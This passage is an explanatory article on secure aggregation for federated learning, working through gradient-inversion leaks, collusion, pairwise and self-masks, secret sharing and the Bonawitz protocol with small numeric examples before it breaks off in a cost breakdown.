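# Secure aggregation in federated learning with semi-honest parties: what masking guarantees and what collusion breaks

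## Background: federated learning, sums, and the tools that hide their parts

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without copying the data to one place. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central computer combines into a better model. Google researchers introduced the name in 2016, with phone keyboards as a leading example. A model that predicts the next word learns best from what people type, which includes passwords and private messages.

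Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols for the combining step in federated learning. Each client is a party that holds private data and contributes an update, a vector of numbers computed from that data. The server, the central party that combines the updates, learns their sum but no individual client's update.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) set out the standard recipe, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains the model for some steps on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results to get the new model, and the next round begins. In the simplest version each client takes a single step, so its update is a gradient, which gives the direction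 and size of the change to each number in the model that would reduce the error on that client's data. Taking many local steps before each average cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments, which matters a great deal when the clients are phones on home wi-fi.

Clients with more data count for more in the average. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, and three clients with 10, 30 and 60 training examples have gradients of 4, 2 and 1. The weighted average is (10 × 4 + 30 × 2 + 60 × 1) / 100 = 1.6. Each client can send its number of examples and the product of that number and its gradient: (10, 40), (30, 60) and (60, 60). The server adds the first figures to get 100 and the second to get 160, then divides 160 by 100.

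The server used only the two totals, so any other three pairs with the same totals would have produced the same model. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) based their case for secure aggregation on the fact that the server doesn't need to see any individual update, so a protocol can hide each one without affecting the training.

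### What an update gives away

A client's model update can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues correctly argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will usually contain much less, but even that smaller amount can be sensitive when the data is someone's text messages. Their paper gives the example of a model with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, where the gradient for an entry is non-zero only if the client's text contains that word. The non-zero entries of the update then list the words the person typed. Removing the sender's name from the update does not help much, because the list is still readable.

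Images can leak as well, and an attacker can sometimes recover them by simple division. Many networks begin with a layer of units, each of which multiplies the input by some weights, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs zero if the result is negative. When exactly one training example x gives a unit a positive output, the gradient for the unit's weights is c times x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c is a number the attacker does not know. If x is (3, 8) and c is 0.2, the update contains (0.6, 1.6) and 0.2, and dividing the first by the second gives (3, 8).

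When several examples activate the same unit, the division yields a useless blend. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows a way around this. The server recovers the examples that are the only ones to activate some unit, uses its copy of the model to calculate their contribution to the update, subtracts it, and repeats this on the remainder. A server that only observed recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. The setup favoured the attack, because the network had two layers, the first of the vulnerable kind, with freshly randomised weights, and each client took one training step. Many image models start with a different sort of layer, and phones usually take many steps. Still, the attacker needed only one update from one round and no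 special access.

Earlier attacks adjusted invented data until its gradient matched the real one. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2024 explainer from the US standards agency NIST, shows near-perfect copies of training images that researchers extracted this way from several kinds of model. According to the literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have since extended such attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to the text used to train language models.

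All of these attacks start from a single client's update. If the server in the keyboard example cannot see individual updates, it learns that one or more clients typed a certain word, but not which ones. NIST calls this protection input privacy and uses output privacy for limits on what the finished model reveals. Secure aggregation provides input privacy, but how much the sum reveals is a separate problem.

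### Semi-honest, malicious, colluding

Whether a protocol hides the updates depends on what the parties trying to see them are willing to do. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* gives the two usual categories. Semi-honest parties, often called "honest-but-curious", follow the protocol exactly but study everything they receive. Malicious parties may depart from the protocol in any way. The term "semi-honest" is slightly misleading, because such a party may be as hostile as any other.

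A server is semi-honest if it runs the training as advertised but keeps a copy of every update and later tries the division trick on them. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the real attacker behind this assumption as one who cannot deploy new code on the server but can store and process all the data that reaches it. An intruder who copies the logs would fit this description, as would an employee with permission to read but not to write.

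A malicious server can recover more by tampering with the model it sends out. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested this attack. They set the first-layer biases so that the number of examples activating each unit followed a pattern suited to their subtraction method. Without any outside data, they recovered 98 per cent of the examples in a batch of 300, while the clients trained exactly as instructed.

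Collusion means that parties pool what they know, and a group that does so is a coalition. Suppose an electricity supplier learns only that three households used 450 units between them. If two of the households tell the supplier that they used 100 and 50, the supplier knows that the third used 300. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent this, but a good one can prevent the coalition from learning anything more.

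Papers differ on whether the semi-honest model includes collusion. *DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012), a scheme for smart electricity meters, mentions users who collude with the supplier only under its dishonest adversary. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) lets a semi-honest server and semi-honest clients combine their knowledge, as does most work on secure aggregation. Whether parties collude is independent of whether they follow the protocol, since they can obey every rule during the round and share what they learned afterwards.

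### Remainders and random masks

The basic way to hide a number is to add a random number, called a mask, to it. For this to work properly, the addition has to wrap around like the hours on a clock. Arithmetic modulo R does this by keeping only the remainder after division by R. Modulo 100, for instance, adding the mask 50 to 70 gives 20, and subtracting the mask from 20 gives 70 again.

Suppose a client holds the value 7, draws a mask at random from 0 to 99, gets 63, and sends the sum modulo 100, which is 70. Someone who sees the 70 can explain it as a value of 7 with a mask of 63, a value of 0 with a mask of 70, or a value of 99 with a mask of 71. Every possible value goes with exactly one mask, and all the masks were equally likely, so an observer learns nothing about the value from the 70. Ordinary addition would leak information, because a client with the value 90 and the mask 63 would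 send 153, and since the mask is at most 99, an observer would know that the value is at least 54.

The modulus R has to be larger than the largest possible sum, or the total can wrap around and come out wrong. If 1,024 clients each hold a number between 0 and 65,535 (16 bits), the total can reach 67,107,840, so each entry needs 26 bits. Updates also contain fractions and negative numbers, while this arithmetic works on whole numbers from zero up, so clients clip their entries to a fixed range, then shift, scale and round them. For example, with a range of −1 to 1 and two decimal places, three clients' entries of 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1 become 150, 75 and 110, which add up to 335. The server subtracts 100 for each client and divides by 100 to get 0.35, the sum of the original entries.

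A mask must be as long as the update it hides, and an update may have millions of entries. To avoid sending such long masks, clients can use a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random secret, the seed, into a sequence of any length and always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Two clients who share a 32-byte seed can therefore generate the same mask of a million entries, which would take 3.25 megabytes to send at 26 bits an entry. This makes the privacy slightly weaker. A truly random mask hides the update even from an observer with unlimited computing power, while the claim for a pseudorandom mask is only that no feasible computation can distinguish it from a random one as long as the seed stays secret.

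### Agreeing on a secret through the server

Phones generally cannot contact each other directly, so the server has to relay every message between them. Two clients who want a common seed must therefore agree on it through messages the server can read. Diffie-Hellman key agreement lets them do this without revealing the seed to the server.

The clients start from two public numbers, say 23 and 5, and work modulo 23. Alice picks a secret exponent, 7, and publishes 5 to the power 7, which is 17. Bob picks 3 and publishes 5 to the power 3, which is 10. Alice raises Bob's 10 to her power 7 and gets 14. Bob raises Alice's 17 to his power 3 and also gets 14, because both have computed 5 to the power 21. The server has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10. With numbers this small it could try every exponent, but in the groups that real systems use, nobody knows a feasible way to do so on an ordinary computer.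 The clients then put the shared number through a hash function, which turns it into a string they can use as a seed or an encryption key. The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption is that somebody who holds both public values cannot tell that string from a random one.

This is one of the steps that depend on the semi-honest assumption. A server that relays the public values faithfully learns nothing useful. A malicious server could give Alice a value of its own in place of Bob's, do the same to Bob, and read everything they send each other. Bonawitz and colleagues conceded this in 2016 but judged it tolerable for phones that have no independent way of checking each other's identity, partly because the code for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit.

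Clients also need to send each other private messages. They use a second Diffie-Hellman key pair to agree on an encryption key, encrypt the message, and send it through the server. The encryption is authenticated, so the recipient can detect any alteration. The server still sees who is writing to whom.

### Splitting a secret into shares

When a phone loses its connection, any secret that only it knows is lost too. Shamir secret sharing guards against this by splitting the secret among several parties so that a large enough group of them can recover it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. Ordinary locks would require 462 locks on the cabinet and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's algebraic scheme requires each scientist to carry only one number.

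Let the secret be 42 and let any two people be able to recover it. The owner draws a random slope, say 5, and forms the line 42 + 5x, working modulo the prime 97. The shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. The secret is the height at x = 0. Two points fix a line, so any two shares are enough:

- from the first and second, 2 × 47 − 52 = 42;
- from the second and third, 3 × 52 − 2 × 57 = 42;
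- from the first and third, the slope is (57 − 47) / 2 = 5, and 47 − 5 = 42.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of 47 knows that the line passes through 47 at x = 1, but the line could start from 42 with slope 5, from 0 with slope 47, or from 96 with slope 48 (96 + 48 = 144, which is 47 modulo 97). Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner drew the slope at random, so all 97 remain equally likely.

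To require t shares instead of two, the owner uses a curve with t − 1 random coefficients, which t points determine but t − 1 points do not. The number t is called the threshold. A lower threshold tolerates more lost phones but lets a smaller coalition rebuild the secret.

Adding shares of two secrets gives shares of their sum. If somebody else shares the secret 10 with the line 10 + 3x, the first two shares are 13 and 16. Adding them to the first secret's shares, 47 and 52, gives 60 and 68, and 2 × 60 − 68 = 52, the sum of the two secrets. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes a simple protocol that applies this to whole updates. Each client splits its update among all the clients, each client adds up the shares it holds, and the server combines the results into the total. Each share is as long as the update, so in a group of a hundred, every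 client would send about a hundred updates' worth of data.

### Where the method came from

Masks that cancel are older than federated learning. David Chaum's dining cryptographers networks used them in the 1980s to let a member of a group send a message without revealing who sent it. Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia brought the idea to smart meters in 2011. An electricity supplier wanted a neighbourhood's total consumption every few minutes, but frequent readings from a single home show which appliances the occupants run and when. In their scheme, pairs of meters agreed on keys by Diffie-Hellman. One meter in each pair added a number derived from the key and the other subtracted it, so the numbers cancelled in the supplier's total. If some meters went silent, the supplier asked the others for a correction, but if another meter failed before answering, the total was lost.

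This risk was modest for meters on a fixed network that each sent one number, but serious for phones. The correction was also as long as the data, so for a model update it nearly doubled the upload. The 2016 workshop paper from Google kept the cancelling masks but generated them from seeds. Clients gave each other Shamir shares of the short secrets used to derive the masks, so the server could still finish the sum with up to a third of the clients gone. The 2017 conference paper added formal security proofs, a version that withstands malicious parties, and measurements from a working prototype.

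*DisAgg* (2026) describes that protocol, usually called SecAgg, as the first practical one of its kind. Daly and colleagues report that Google has since used a more efficient descendant to train language models for its Gboard keyboard and the text selection feature in Android. The basic components have barely changed. The semi-honest protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) protects models trained on recordings of brain activity. In each round, every client generates two new key pairs, expands seeds into masks, adds the masks modulo 2³², and gives Shamir shares to the other clients in case it drops out.

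## State what must stay secret, and from whom

Anyone adding up private numbers should write down the guarantee they need before looking at protocols. The guarantee has to name the parties, the coalitions they might form, and what each coalition may learn. Suppose five hospitals want to know how many patients they treated together for a rare disease last month. Hospital A treated 12, B 31, C 9, D 28 and E 20, for a total of 100. A server adds the counts, and each hospital wants to keep its own count to itself.

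### A trusted outsider

The simplest description of what should happen uses an imaginary outsider whom everyone trusts. Each hospital privately tells the outsider its number, and the outsider adds them up and announces only the total, 100. Cryptographers call this the ideal world. A real protocol is secure if no participant can learn or do more than they could in the ideal world, and a formal proof makes that comparison exact.

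An alternative would be to list the properties a protocol should have and check each one. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) gives such a list but doesn't use it as the definition, because a list can miss a property that matters for a particular use. One property that is easy to miss is that cheating parties must choose their inputs independently of everyone else's. With some encryption schemes, a bidder who sees a rival's encrypted bid of $100 can turn it into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without learning the amount, and so win the auction even though every bid stays secret. This can't happen in the ideal world, where the bidder never sees the rival's bid in any form.

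The hospitals also have to decide who learns the sum. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, only the server does. They proved that any number of clients can pool everything they know and, without the server, still learn nothing about the other clients' inputs. That proof covers only the summation. In federated learning, the server then sends out the new model, and a client can subtract the old model from it to get the average update. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that all the clients but one can then remove their own contributions from the average and recover the last client's model weights exactly. A guarantee for federated learning should therefore list the clients among those who learn the result.

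### What colluders learn by subtraction

If hospitals A, B, C and D collude with the server, they can subtract their combined 80 patients from the total of 100 and learn that E has 20. They could do the same if a trusted outsider announced the total, so no protocol that reveals the total can prevent it. In general, a server that colludes with c of the n clients always learns the sum of the other n − c inputs.

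The table shows how quickly the protection weakens. The last column gives the number of ways to split the remaining sum among the hospitals outside the coalition, if each figure can be any whole number from zero up.

| Hospitals colluding with the server | Sum of the others | Possible splits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4,598,126 |
| A | 88 | 121,485 |
| A, B | 57 | 1,711 |
| A, B, C | 48 | 49 |
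| A, B, C, D | 20 | 1 |

If three hospitals collude, they learn only that D and E treated 48 patients between them, which leaves at most 49 possible splits. If the colluders know from other sources that D and E each treat at least 15 such patients a month, only 19 splits remain. If the sum for D and E had been 0, the colluders would have known both figures.

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that in their protocol, a semi-honest server colluding with fewer than t clients learns nothing about the remaining inputs beyond their sum, where t is the secret-sharing threshold. If fewer than t clients send their masked inputs, the coalition doesn't even learn the sum. The theorem assumes the coalition is fixed before the round begins. Lindell and Pinkas distinguish this from an attacker who chooses which parties to corrupt while the protocol is running, as a hacker might. A written guarantee should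 specify which kind of attacker it covers.

### Leaks from the output and leaks from the protocol

Lindell and Pinkas focus on computing a result without revealing anything else, and mostly assume that the result itself is either safe to release or too important to do without.

Output leakage is whatever people can infer from the permitted result, however good the protocol. The exposure of hospital E is an example. Lindell and Pinkas give another, in which two parties compute the median of their combined data. Suppose one party holds 7, 8 and 9, and learns that the median, taken as the third smallest of the six values, is 3. Its own values are all larger than 3, so it knows that the other party's three values are all 3 or less.

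Protocol leakage is anything that messages or metadata reveal beyond the permitted result. In the keyboard model with one entry per word, for example, a phone might save bandwidth by masking and sending only the non-zero entries of its update. The masks would hide the values perfectly, but the server would see which entries the phone sent, and so which words its owner typed.

A deliberate design choice can also create protocol leakage. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* offers an optional helper, the auxiliary notary, that lets clients check the server's total. Each client sends the notary five numbers, each a weighted sum of all the entries in its unmasked update, with publicly known random weights. The notary cannot determine the update's roughly 60,000 entries from five sums, but it can test a guess at the update by computing the same sums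 and comparing them. The paper acknowledges that these numbers may reveal limited information and assumes that the notary does not collude with the server. A guarantee for this version would have to name the notary as a party and state what it learns.

Better cryptography can remove protocol leakage, but only changing the output can reduce output leakage, for example by including more clients, adding noise, or not releasing the sum.

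### What the usual protocols leave in the open

A protocol with a proof of privacy still leaves some facts unprotected. The theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues assumes the coalition already knows everything in this list.

| Fact | Why the protocol uses it | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | To deliver keys and shares | That a hospital treats the disease at all, or that a phone was online at a given hour |
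| Who dropped out, and at which stage | To decide which masks to remove | Unreliable connections, or a client that withdrew |
| Length of the vector | To make masks of the right length | The size of the model |
| Range of values | To stop the total from wrapping around | An upper limit on every client's entries |
| Number of clients in the sum | To decode and average the total | How few inputs the total combines |

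The clients should fix the vector length and the range without looking at their data. If the hospitals set the range to 0–31 because 31 was the largest figure that month, they would publish B's figure, though not B's name. A range of 0–1,000 reveals only what an outsider could have guessed.

The participant list is harmless in a single round but reveals more when the same clients report again. Suppose the hospitals repeat the sum an hour later with the same figures, but E has lost its connection. The server sees the total fall from 100 to 80 and E missing from the list, so it learns that E's figure is 20. Schemes that mask the data itself may also reveal how many features each party holds.

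With the ledger in hand, the hospitals can write their guarantee in a few lines:

The parties are five hospitals, each with a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and one server. All of them follow the protocol. The server may pool what it knows with up to three hospitals, and this coalition does not change during the round. The coalition learns only its own numbers, the sum of the other hospitals' numbers, and the facts in the ledger. If any hospital drops out before sending its number, nobody learns any sum.

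The hospitals need the strict rule in the last line because if A, B and C were colluding and D dropped out, a sum over the remaining four would reveal E's figure to the colluders. The hospitals could tolerate one dropout if they planned for at most two colluders, because the sum would still include figures from at least two honest hospitals.

### Hiding the size of each dataset

The ledger does not cover the sample counts used to weight the average. The server needs their total, and the easiest way to provide it is for each client to send its count in the clear beside its masked update. The server then learns how many training examples each phone or hospital holds, even if the masking is flawless. For a model trained on patients with one disease, that count is the same figure the five hospitals were trying to hide.

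Giving every client equal weight would remove the need for counts, but it would change the model. With the three clients from the earlier example, whose gradients were 4, 2 and 1, the average would be 2.33 instead of 1.6.

Bonawitz and colleagues describe a fix that keeps the weights. Each client sends the same count and product as in that example, but appends the count to the product as one extra entry and masks the whole vector. In the table below, the clients work modulo 1,000 with random masks that add up to zero.

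| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, count × gradient | 10, 40 | 30, 60 | 60, 60 | 100, 160 |
| Masks | 412, 835 | 730, 291 | 858, 874 | 0, 0 |
| What the client sends | 422, 875 | 760, 351 | 918, 934 | 100, 160 |

The server divides 160 by 100 and gets 1.6 without seeing any client's count. But it does learn the total count, so if clients 1 and 3 collude with the server, they can subtract their own values from the totals and find that client 2 had 30 examples and a gradient of 2. If they collude without the server, they see only the new model, which gives them the 1.6 but not the total count. They can work out that client 2's gradient is 1.6 + 12/w, where w is its count, but they can't determine the exact gradient because w is masked.

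Every entry needs its own mask. *Covariances for Free* (2024) applies the same fix to image classification, where each client masks its image count for each category and, separately, that count times the average of those images' features. The paper's formula adds a single mask to all of a client's counts. This is probably shorthand, but following it literally would leak the differences between counts. With counts of 12 and 3 and a mask of 500, the client would send 512 and 503, and the server would learn that the counts differ by 9.

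Totals for each category also reveal more than one overall total. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026), clients upload feature sums and counts for each category through secure aggregation, so the server never needs an individual client's counts. But if only one hospital has patients in some category, the total for that category is that hospital's own figure. The server adds random noise to the feature sums only after seeing the exact sums, so the noise protects the data from people who later use the results but not from the server. Each client also computes figures only for the categories it holds. An implementation has to fill in masked zeros for the others, or the server will see which categories each client lacks.

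Multiplying each update by the client's example count can make the numbers too large to add up. If each entry of an update takes 22 bits and a client can have up to 256 examples, the product takes 30 bits, and arithmetic modulo 2³² has room for the sum of only four clients' products. The clinical EEG system avoids this by first dividing each count by a public maximum. In its ten-client runs, the maximum was 256 and each client held 250 recordings. A client encodes its weight as 250/256 × 2²², which is 4,096,000, multiplies its update by 250/256, converts the result to whole numbers of at most 22 bits, and masks the weight and the update together. Eight of the ten clients trained in each run, so their weights added up to 32,768,000. Each recording contributes 16,384 to that sum, so the server learns that the eight clients held 2,000 recordings in total. The public maximum reveals only that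 no client had more than 256.

That system builds on Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. According to the documentation of Flower's *SecAggPlusWorkflow*, each client uploads its weight and its weighted model under masks. The client program, Flower's *Source code for flwr.client.mod.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_mod* (2025), does this, but it seems to delete only the model's arrays from the original training result before replying, which would leave the number of examples unmasked in the message. The server program, Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_workflow* (2025), rebuilds a training result for each client from that message, to stay compatible with older averaging code. If the count is sent this way, a semi-honest server can read every client's count, which the extra masked entry was meant to hide. Anyone who deploys the software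 should inspect the messages it sends. The EEG experiments would not have exposed the problem, because all the clients in a run held the same number of recordings.

Timing can also leak the count. A client that makes a fixed number of passes over its data takes longer when it has more data, so a server that records when each update arrives can roughly compare the dataset sizes of clients with similar hardware. Bonawitz and colleagues prove their results for a network that runs in synchronised rounds, so their analysis leaves out arrival times.

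### What semi-honest security leaves out

A semi-honest guarantee covers secrecy among parties who follow the protocol, but not the correctness of the total if somebody departs from it. A client might send malformed shares that spoil the result, or values outside the agreed range. Bonawitz and colleagues note that even the version of their protocol for malicious parties protects only the privacy of honest clients' inputs, and that a client who doubles its real values would be hard to catch.

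The protocol also does not guarantee honest inputs. If hospital B reports 3 patients instead of 31, the protocol will add the 3, as would the trusted outsider. Zero-knowledge proofs can limit false reports by letting a client show that its number lies within a range without revealing it. They could not show that 3 was the wrong number, though, since it is within any sensible range. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that a single range proof would use more resources than their entire protocol. The EEG paper's review describes a later system, ACORN, that combines secure aggregation with range proofs.

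The guarantee also doesn't protect against a server that lies. The server could leave E out and announce 80 as the total for all five hospitals. The notary in the EEG system might not notice, because it relies on the server for the list of contributors. If the server removed E from both the list and the total, the check would pass.

A lying server can also break privacy by inventing clients. It could tell E that four other hospitals were in the round and play all four itself. E would agree on masks with the fake hospitals and give them shares of its secrets, so the server could remove every mask from E's number. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this in the version of their protocol for malicious parties, where a public registry of keys lets each client check that its messages come from other registered clients, not the server.

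## Mask the updates and recover the sum when clients drop out

The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017 is easiest to understand by starting from a simple version and adding the other parts one at a time, since each part fixes a fault in the version before it. Three clients with the values 12, 7 and 30 are enough to illustrate every part. They work modulo 100, and the server should end up with the total, 49.

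### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a pairwise mask, that the server does not know. Suppose clients 1 and 2 share the mask 45, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 60. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its value and the other client subtracts it.

| Client | Value | Masks | Upload (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
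| 1 | 12 | + 45 + 81 | 38 |
| 2 | 7 | − 45 + 60 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | − 81 − 60 | 89 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 49 | 0 | 49 |

Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the uploads have the same total as the values.

The uploads reveal nothing about the values except their sum modulo 100. For example, if the values had been 0, 0 and 49, the masks 45, 93 and 67 would have produced the same three uploads. Any three values that add up to 49 modulo 100 fit the uploads with exactly 100 sets of masks, so the uploads give the server no reason to favor one set of values over another.

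Masking still protects the other two clients if client 2 colludes with the server. Client 2 could give the server its two masks, and the server could remove them from the other uploads to get 93 for client 1 and 49 for client 3. These add up to 42 modulo 100, which is the sum of 12 and 30, but the mask of 81 shared by clients 1 and 3 still hides their individual values.

### Rounding, and a modulus that is large enough

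Clients have to convert their updates to whole numbers before masking them, and ordinary rounding can erase a small change that many clients share. If 1,000 clients each have the entry 0.004 and round it to the nearest 0.01, they all get 0, and so the average is 0. Bonawitz and colleagues mentioned stochastic rounding as an option in 2016. With this method, each client rounds 0.004 up to 0.01 with probability 0.4 and down to 0 otherwise, so about 400 clients round up and the average is close to 0.004.

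If n clients each send a whole number from 0 to R_U − 1, the total can reach n(R_U − 1), so the modulus R must be at least n(R_U − 1) + 1. Three clients with values from 0 to 33 need a modulus of at least 3 × 33 + 1 = 100, so 100 is just large enough for the example. If client 3 had 90 instead of 30, the true total would be 109, but the server would get 9 with no sign of an error.

The default settings of Flower's *SecAggWorkflow* are typical of current software. It clips every model parameter to between −8 and 8, maps it to one of 2²² integers (about 4.2 million), and adds modulo 2³². Neighbouring values are then about 0.000004 apart, and the total can include 1,024 clients without wrapping. The documented requirement is only that the modulus be a power of two and larger than the range of one client's integers, which does not rule out wrapping. Raising the range to 2²⁴ for extra precision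 would meet that requirement but reduce the limit to 256 clients.

Dividing each client's example count by a public maximum also reduces precision somewhat. Flower's default maximum is 1,000, so a client with 10 examples shrinks its parameters to a hundredth of their size before rounding and uses only about 42,000 of the 4.2 million available integers. The documentation therefore warns against setting the maximum too high.

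### Seeds instead of long masks

Suppose 1,000 clients each have an update with a million 26-bit entries. If they exchanged the masks themselves, each client would have to handle 999 masks of 3.25 megabytes, about 3.2 gigabytes in all, to protect one 3.25-megabyte upload.

Clients can avoid this by using Diffie-Hellman to agree on short seeds. Each client publishes one public key and combines its private key with every other client's public key to get a different seed for each partner. It therefore downloads only 999 public keys of 32 bytes each, or about 32 kilobytes.

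### When a client disappears

Suppose client 3 loses its connection before it uploads anything. The server has the masked values 38 and 22, which add up to 60, but the original values of clients 1 and 2 add up to 19. The difference is 41, which is the sum modulo 100 of 81 and 60, the masks that clients 1 and 2 added and client 3 would have subtracted. Those masks are random, so the server cannot recover 19 from the masked total.

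The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with client 3, regenerate the masks, and subtract them. This works if everyone answers. If another client drops out before answering, its masks also remain in the sum and the server has to ask again. In the worst case, the server could have to make as many requests as there are clients.

Shamir secret sharing solves this. Before anyone uploads, each client splits its private masking key into shares, any t of which can rebuild it, and gives one to each of the other clients. When client 3 drops out, the server collects t shares of its key from the remaining clients, rebuilds the key, and combines it with the public keys of clients 1 and 2 to regenerate the masks 81 and 60. Subtracting them gives 60 − 81 − 60 = −81, which is 19 modulo 100. The server can still recover the sum after further dropouts as long as t clients remain.

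Sharing the key also keeps the messages small. With 1,000 clients, each client has 999 seeds, but all of them can be computed from its one private key and the public keys the server already has.

### The late upload and the self-mask

Suppose client 3 was only slow. At the deadline, the server concludes that client 3 has dropped out, rebuilds client 3's key, and removes 81 and 60 from the total. A second later, client 3's upload of 89 arrives. The server can now compute 89 + 81 + 60 = 230, which modulo 100 is client 3's value, 30.

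A slow connection can expose a client to a server that follows the protocol exactly, so Bonawitz and colleagues concluded in 2016 that this version is not secure even against a semi-honest server. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, points out that a malicious server could do the same on purpose by marking a client as dropped, collecting the shares, and then unmasking the update it had already received.

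To prevent this, each client adds a second mask that it shares with nobody, the self-mask. It generates the self-mask from a random seed of its own and gives the other clients Shamir shares of that seed too. Suppose the self-masks are 15, 52 and 70:

| Client | Upload with pairwise masks only | Self-mask | Final upload (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 15 | 53 |
| 2 | 22 | 52 | 74 |
| 3 | 89 | 70 | 59 |

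If all three uploads arrive, they add up to 186, or 86 modulo 100. The clients send the server their shares of the three self-mask seeds. The server rebuilds the seeds, regenerates the self-masks and subtracts them: 86 − 15 − 52 − 70 = −51, which is 49 modulo 100.

If client 3's upload is missing, the server has 53 + 74 = 127, which is 27 modulo 100. It rebuilds the self-mask seeds of clients 1 and 2 and the masking key of client 3, then computes 27 − 15 − 52 − 81 − 60 = −181, which is 19 modulo 100. If client 3's upload of 59 arrives late, the server can add back 81 and 60 to get 200, which is 0 modulo 100. That is client 3's value plus a self-mask the server does not know, so the value could be anything.

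The server therefore needs one of two secrets for each client. If the client's upload arrived in time, the server needs the self-mask seed, and the pairwise masks still hide the value. If the upload didn't arrive, the server needs the masking key, and the self-mask hides the value if the upload arrives late. Anyone with both secrets for client 3 could compute 59 + 81 + 60 − 70 = 130 and recover the 30. So for each client, the surviving clients release shares of one secret or the other, but never both.

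Rebuilding client 3's key exposes some of the masks on the surviving clients' uploads. When the server subtracts the 15 and the 81 from client 1's upload of 53, it gets −43, which is 57 modulo 100. That is client 1's value of 12 plus the mask of 45 it shares with client 2. The value stays hidden as long as client 1 shares a mask with at least one other surviving client that is not colluding with the server.

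In Ács and Castelluccia's smart-meter scheme, each meter also used a second mask, or self-mask, and included it in the correction it sent the supplier. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that if another meter then failed, the supplier could not safely ask for a second correction, because the new answers could reveal the self-masks and, through them, the readings.

### The four rounds

A complete run between semi-honest parties takes four rounds of messages, all of which go through the server.

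| Round | What each client sends | What the server sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise keys | Two public keys, one for masking and one for encryption | The public keys of every client that replied |
| Share keys | For each other client, an encrypted message with one share of its masking key and one share of its self-mask seed | To each client, the messages addressed to it |
| Masked input | Its update plus all its masks | The list of clients whose uploads arrived |
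| Unmasking | For each client on the list, a share of the self-mask seed, and for each missing client, a share of the masking key | Nothing |

The server continues to the next round only if at least t clients reply, and otherwise gives up without learning a sum.

In the first round, each client generates two key pairs, one for masking and one for encryption, and keeps the private keys. The pairs are separate because the server may later rebuild the private masking key. If the client also used that key for encryption, the server could decrypt the shares of the client's self-mask seed, which it relayed and may have kept. With both the masking key and the seed, the server could again unmask a late upload.

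In the second round, each client draws its self-mask seed and splits both secrets into shares. It puts its own name and the recipient's inside each encrypted message so that the recipient can later check that the server delivered the right one. Each client stores the messages it receives until the last round.

In the third round, each client learns from the messages it has received which other clients are still taking part, and adds pairwise masks only for those. The server therefore has no masks to remove for a client that dropped out before sharing its keys. The server can add each upload to a running total as it arrives, without storing it. The self-masks protect the uploads because a semi-honest server might keep copies anyway.

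In the last round, the clients decrypt the stored messages, check the names, and send the server one share for each client. The server rebuilds the secrets it needs, regenerates the masks, and subtracts them from the total. If a client drops out after uploading its update, the update still counts towards the sum because the other clients can supply enough shares of its self-mask seed. Only a client that drops out after sharing its keys but before uploading leaves uncancelled pairwise masks in the total for the server to remove.

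The either-or rule works only if the server sends every client the same list. A malicious server could tell some clients that client 3 had uploaded and others that it had not, and so collect shares of both of client 3's secrets. The version for malicious parties adds a round in which the clients sign the list and check each other's signatures.

Clients also need new keys for each run. If clients 1, 2 and 3 reused their pairwise masks the next day and client 1's value had risen from 12 to 15, the server could remove the self-mask from client 1's upload on both days, get 38 and 41, and learn that the value had risen by 3. New self-masks would not prevent this, since the server learns the self-mask of every client whose upload arrives.

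### What the protocol costs

The 2017 paper gives each client's computation as O(n² + mn) for n clients and updates of m entries. The n² term comes from creating the secret shares, and the mn term from expanding about n seeds into masks of m entries each. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, generating the masks took 1.4 of a client's 1.7 seconds. Going from 500 to 1,000 clients doubled the client's time.

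Each client also sends and receives more data than it would without protection. For 1,024 clients and 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) of 16 bits each, the protocol uses 1.73 times the size of the plain update:

- The plain update is 2.10 megabytes.
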